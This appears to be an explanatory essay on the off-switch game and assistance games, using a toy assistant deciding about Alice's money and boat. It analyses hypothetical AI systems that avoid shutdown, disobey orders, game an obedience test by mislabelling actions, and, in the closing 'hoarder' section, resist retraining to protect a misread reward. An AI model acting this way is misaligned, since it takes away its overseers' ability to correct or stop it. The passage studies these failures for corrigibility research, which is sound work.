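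Suppose Alice has 3 units of money and the last boat on the market is for sale. A bank offers to add 2 units to her 3 if she agrees never to withdraw any of the 5. If she values having money for its own sake, and gets 1 a year from each unit in the bank, the extra 2 units are worth 20 to her. If money is only a means to her, she loses the boat by making the deposit, and the boat is worth 10. The assistant can sign the contract for her, drop the idea, or ask her.

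| Belief that money is the end | Sign at once | Drop the idea | Let Alice decide | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Letting her decide is never worse, because she accepts when the deposit would benefit her and refuses when it would harm her. For a human who always chooses correctly, the general result is

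$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left-hand side is the value of waiting, and the right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain, as in the last row of the table, it gains nothing by asking and would skip the question if asking took any effort.

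People also make mistakes, which makes waiting for their decision less attractive. If Alice gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and the assistant's belief that money is the end is 0.9, letting her decide is worth 16.1 and signing at once is worth 17, so the assistant signs. At a belief of 0.5, asking is worth 8.5 and signing is worth 5, so it asks. It asks only when its belief is between about 5 and 82 per cent. Below that range it drops the idea, which suits Alice, but above it the assistant signs without consulting her and she loses her boat.

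Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It prefers to wait when

$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;>\; |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and its slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly her choice responds to what the action is worth. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her when it is more uncertain, and more reason to act alone when her choices depend little on what the action is worth. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

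Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In a simulated version of the game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to help, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The human's decision is also assumed to be the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were others, the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

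In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. If Alice refused the deposit because of a rumour that the bank was failing, the assistant would learn little from her refusal about why she wants money.

An assistant may also refuse to defer because it knows something the human doesn't. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version of the game in which the human and the AI have different information. They find that even an AI that assists a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown when both play as well as possible, and that allowing limited communication can make it defer less. If the assistant knows that the boat has a rotten hull and has no time to tell Alice, it might rightly stop her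 from buying it. So a refusal to defer does not by itself show that the assistant has misread her.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as game theory usually does, with Nature picking the value of the action from a probability distribution. In a real assistant, engineers have to supply that distribution and the reward function that goes with it, and they can get either wrong.

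Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates how much damage one such error can do. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the system believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. It then prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it about $\theta$. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of the total, $\theta$ is 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected total is negative whatever the human does.

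An order to shut down does not help if the system can decide whether to obey, because the faulty system has no reason to. If engineers hard-code obedience to it, the human can tell the system to take the safe action and then shut down. She gets 1 when the system works properly and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works, it will, and the expected loss returns.

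Carey also tries rewarding the system for shutting down. A large enough reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly offsets what it loses by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so any small advantage from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a system with no incentive to remove it.

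Engineers could make this kind of error with Alice and still believe that their assistant was suitably unsure. Suppose its reward function always includes money in the bank, and the assistant is unsure only whether each unit is worth 0.5 or 1 a year to her. It then values the permanent deposit at either 10 or 20, and gains nothing by asking. When she buys a boat, its estimate moves towards 0.5 but can never reach zero. To discover its mistake, the assistant would have to consider the possibility that money is worth nothing to her in itself.

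### Obedience and missing reasons

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that can disobey a human's orders. The robot scores each action by a weighted sum of features, such as speed or safety, and infers the weights from the orders. They prove that if the human sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is correct, a robot that infers her preferences can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

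The advantage can disappear if the robot's list of features is wrong. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, a robot with some features missing obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct list and still learned to outperform blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to give the robot too many features rather than too few.

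An assistant may be unable to explain a sensible order if its model is missing a feature. Suppose the only feature in the model is how much money Alice keeps. She has 3 units and tells the assistant to keep 2 and spend 1. Keeping all 3 is best if the weight on money is positive, keeping none is best if it is negative, and every amount is equally good if it is zero. An assistant that acts on a positive or negative weight would never follow the order. Adding a feature for what the money buys would let the assistant explain her order.

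A robot may be able to detect that it is missing features. Milli and colleagues propose that it always obey the first few orders and check, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that order been its first. A robot that uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable should nearly always pass this test if its features are complete. If it often fails, it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the unmodified one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

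Carey objects that the test relies on the assistant's own description of what the human did. If the assistant records two different actions as the same one, it can seem to predict her perfectly. For example, it might record both "put the money in an account that Alice can use" and "put the money in a locked trust" as "save". During the trial period it would watch Alice use the ordinary account and count every choice as a correct prediction. Afterwards it could put everything in the trust and, by its own description, still be following her example.

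### How well current methods solve assistance games

This theory assumes that we can build an assistant that handles its uncertainty well, which was long possible only in very small examples. Laidlaw and colleagues used a far larger one, a Minecraft game with $10^{400}$ possible houses, and a standard reinforcement-learning method failed at it. The assistant was penalized for wrong guesses, and its results also depended on the human's moves, so it learned to build almost nothing. The method that worked, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the human's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible plans.

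The researchers compared it with two imitation-based assistants. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the goal, from 10,000 simulated building sessions. The other received further training on records of an expert human assistant. With the same simulated human player, the results were:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Human building actions |
|---|---|---|
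| None | – | 245 |
| Imitation of builders | 2.3% | 240 |
| Further training on the expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitation-based assistant with further training at 1.7, and a human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a full RLHF assistant, because the standard method does not fit a game with two players.

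Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls of a house too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This is good evidence that an assistant can revise a wrong belief about a goal while working with a person. But the mistake was about the layout of a house. All the goals in the game are buildings, so it cannot test a misreading of why people want resources.

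The 2026 algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues come with mathematical guarantees instead. They measure the shortfall, or regret, over $T$ rounds as

$$R_T = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ are fixed policies for the human and the assistant, and $\pi_H^{(t)}$ and $\pi_A^{(t)}$ are the policies they actually use in that round. To get the tighter bound, $T^{1/2}$ instead of $T^{3/4}$, the two have to agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a change of policy through her actions.

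The factor of $1 - 1/e$ reflects how hard it is to find the best pair of policies. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^{5}$ pairs, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid searching them all by using the fact that each further option the assistant offers adds less than the one before. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share with a per-round shortfall that becomes negligible. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is false.

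These results do not test the misreading either. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so it would learn directly that the year of the boat was worth 10 to Alice and a year of saving was worth nothing. Nobody can give a real assistant those numbers. The rounds are also separate, so people cannot save in one to buy something in the next. A direct test would need a game in which people gather materials before using them, and an assistant that initially thinks people may simply enjoy owning materials.

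### What a clone and a hoarder do with the same evidence

A clone has no belief about Alice's reward to revise. If she buys a boat after training ends, the rule it learned stays the same unless somebody retrains it. A clone that takes recent events into account, as a language model does, may still act differently after seeing the purchase, but only if its training data taught it to. The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues is an exception because it keeps updating its models of the demonstrator and asks the demonstrator when those models disagree.

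The hoarder has adopted the misread reward as its own, so it could interpret the evidence perfectly and still not change its behaviour. It might see Alice buy the boat and conclude, with 99 per cent confidence, that she never cared about money for its own sake. It would then predict her next actions better, but it would keep filling its own account, because its reward no longer depends on what she wants.

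The hoarder's developers could collect new data and train it on a corrected reward, but it would have a reason to prevent this, because the retrained AI would spend the money on Alice's boat, which scores much lower under the hoarder's current reward. An assistant that still assigns some probability to the correct reading of Alice gains by letting her correct it. If it considers only hypotheses in which she wants money for its own sake, it has no more reason than the hoarder to accept a correction, even though the money it protects is meant for her.
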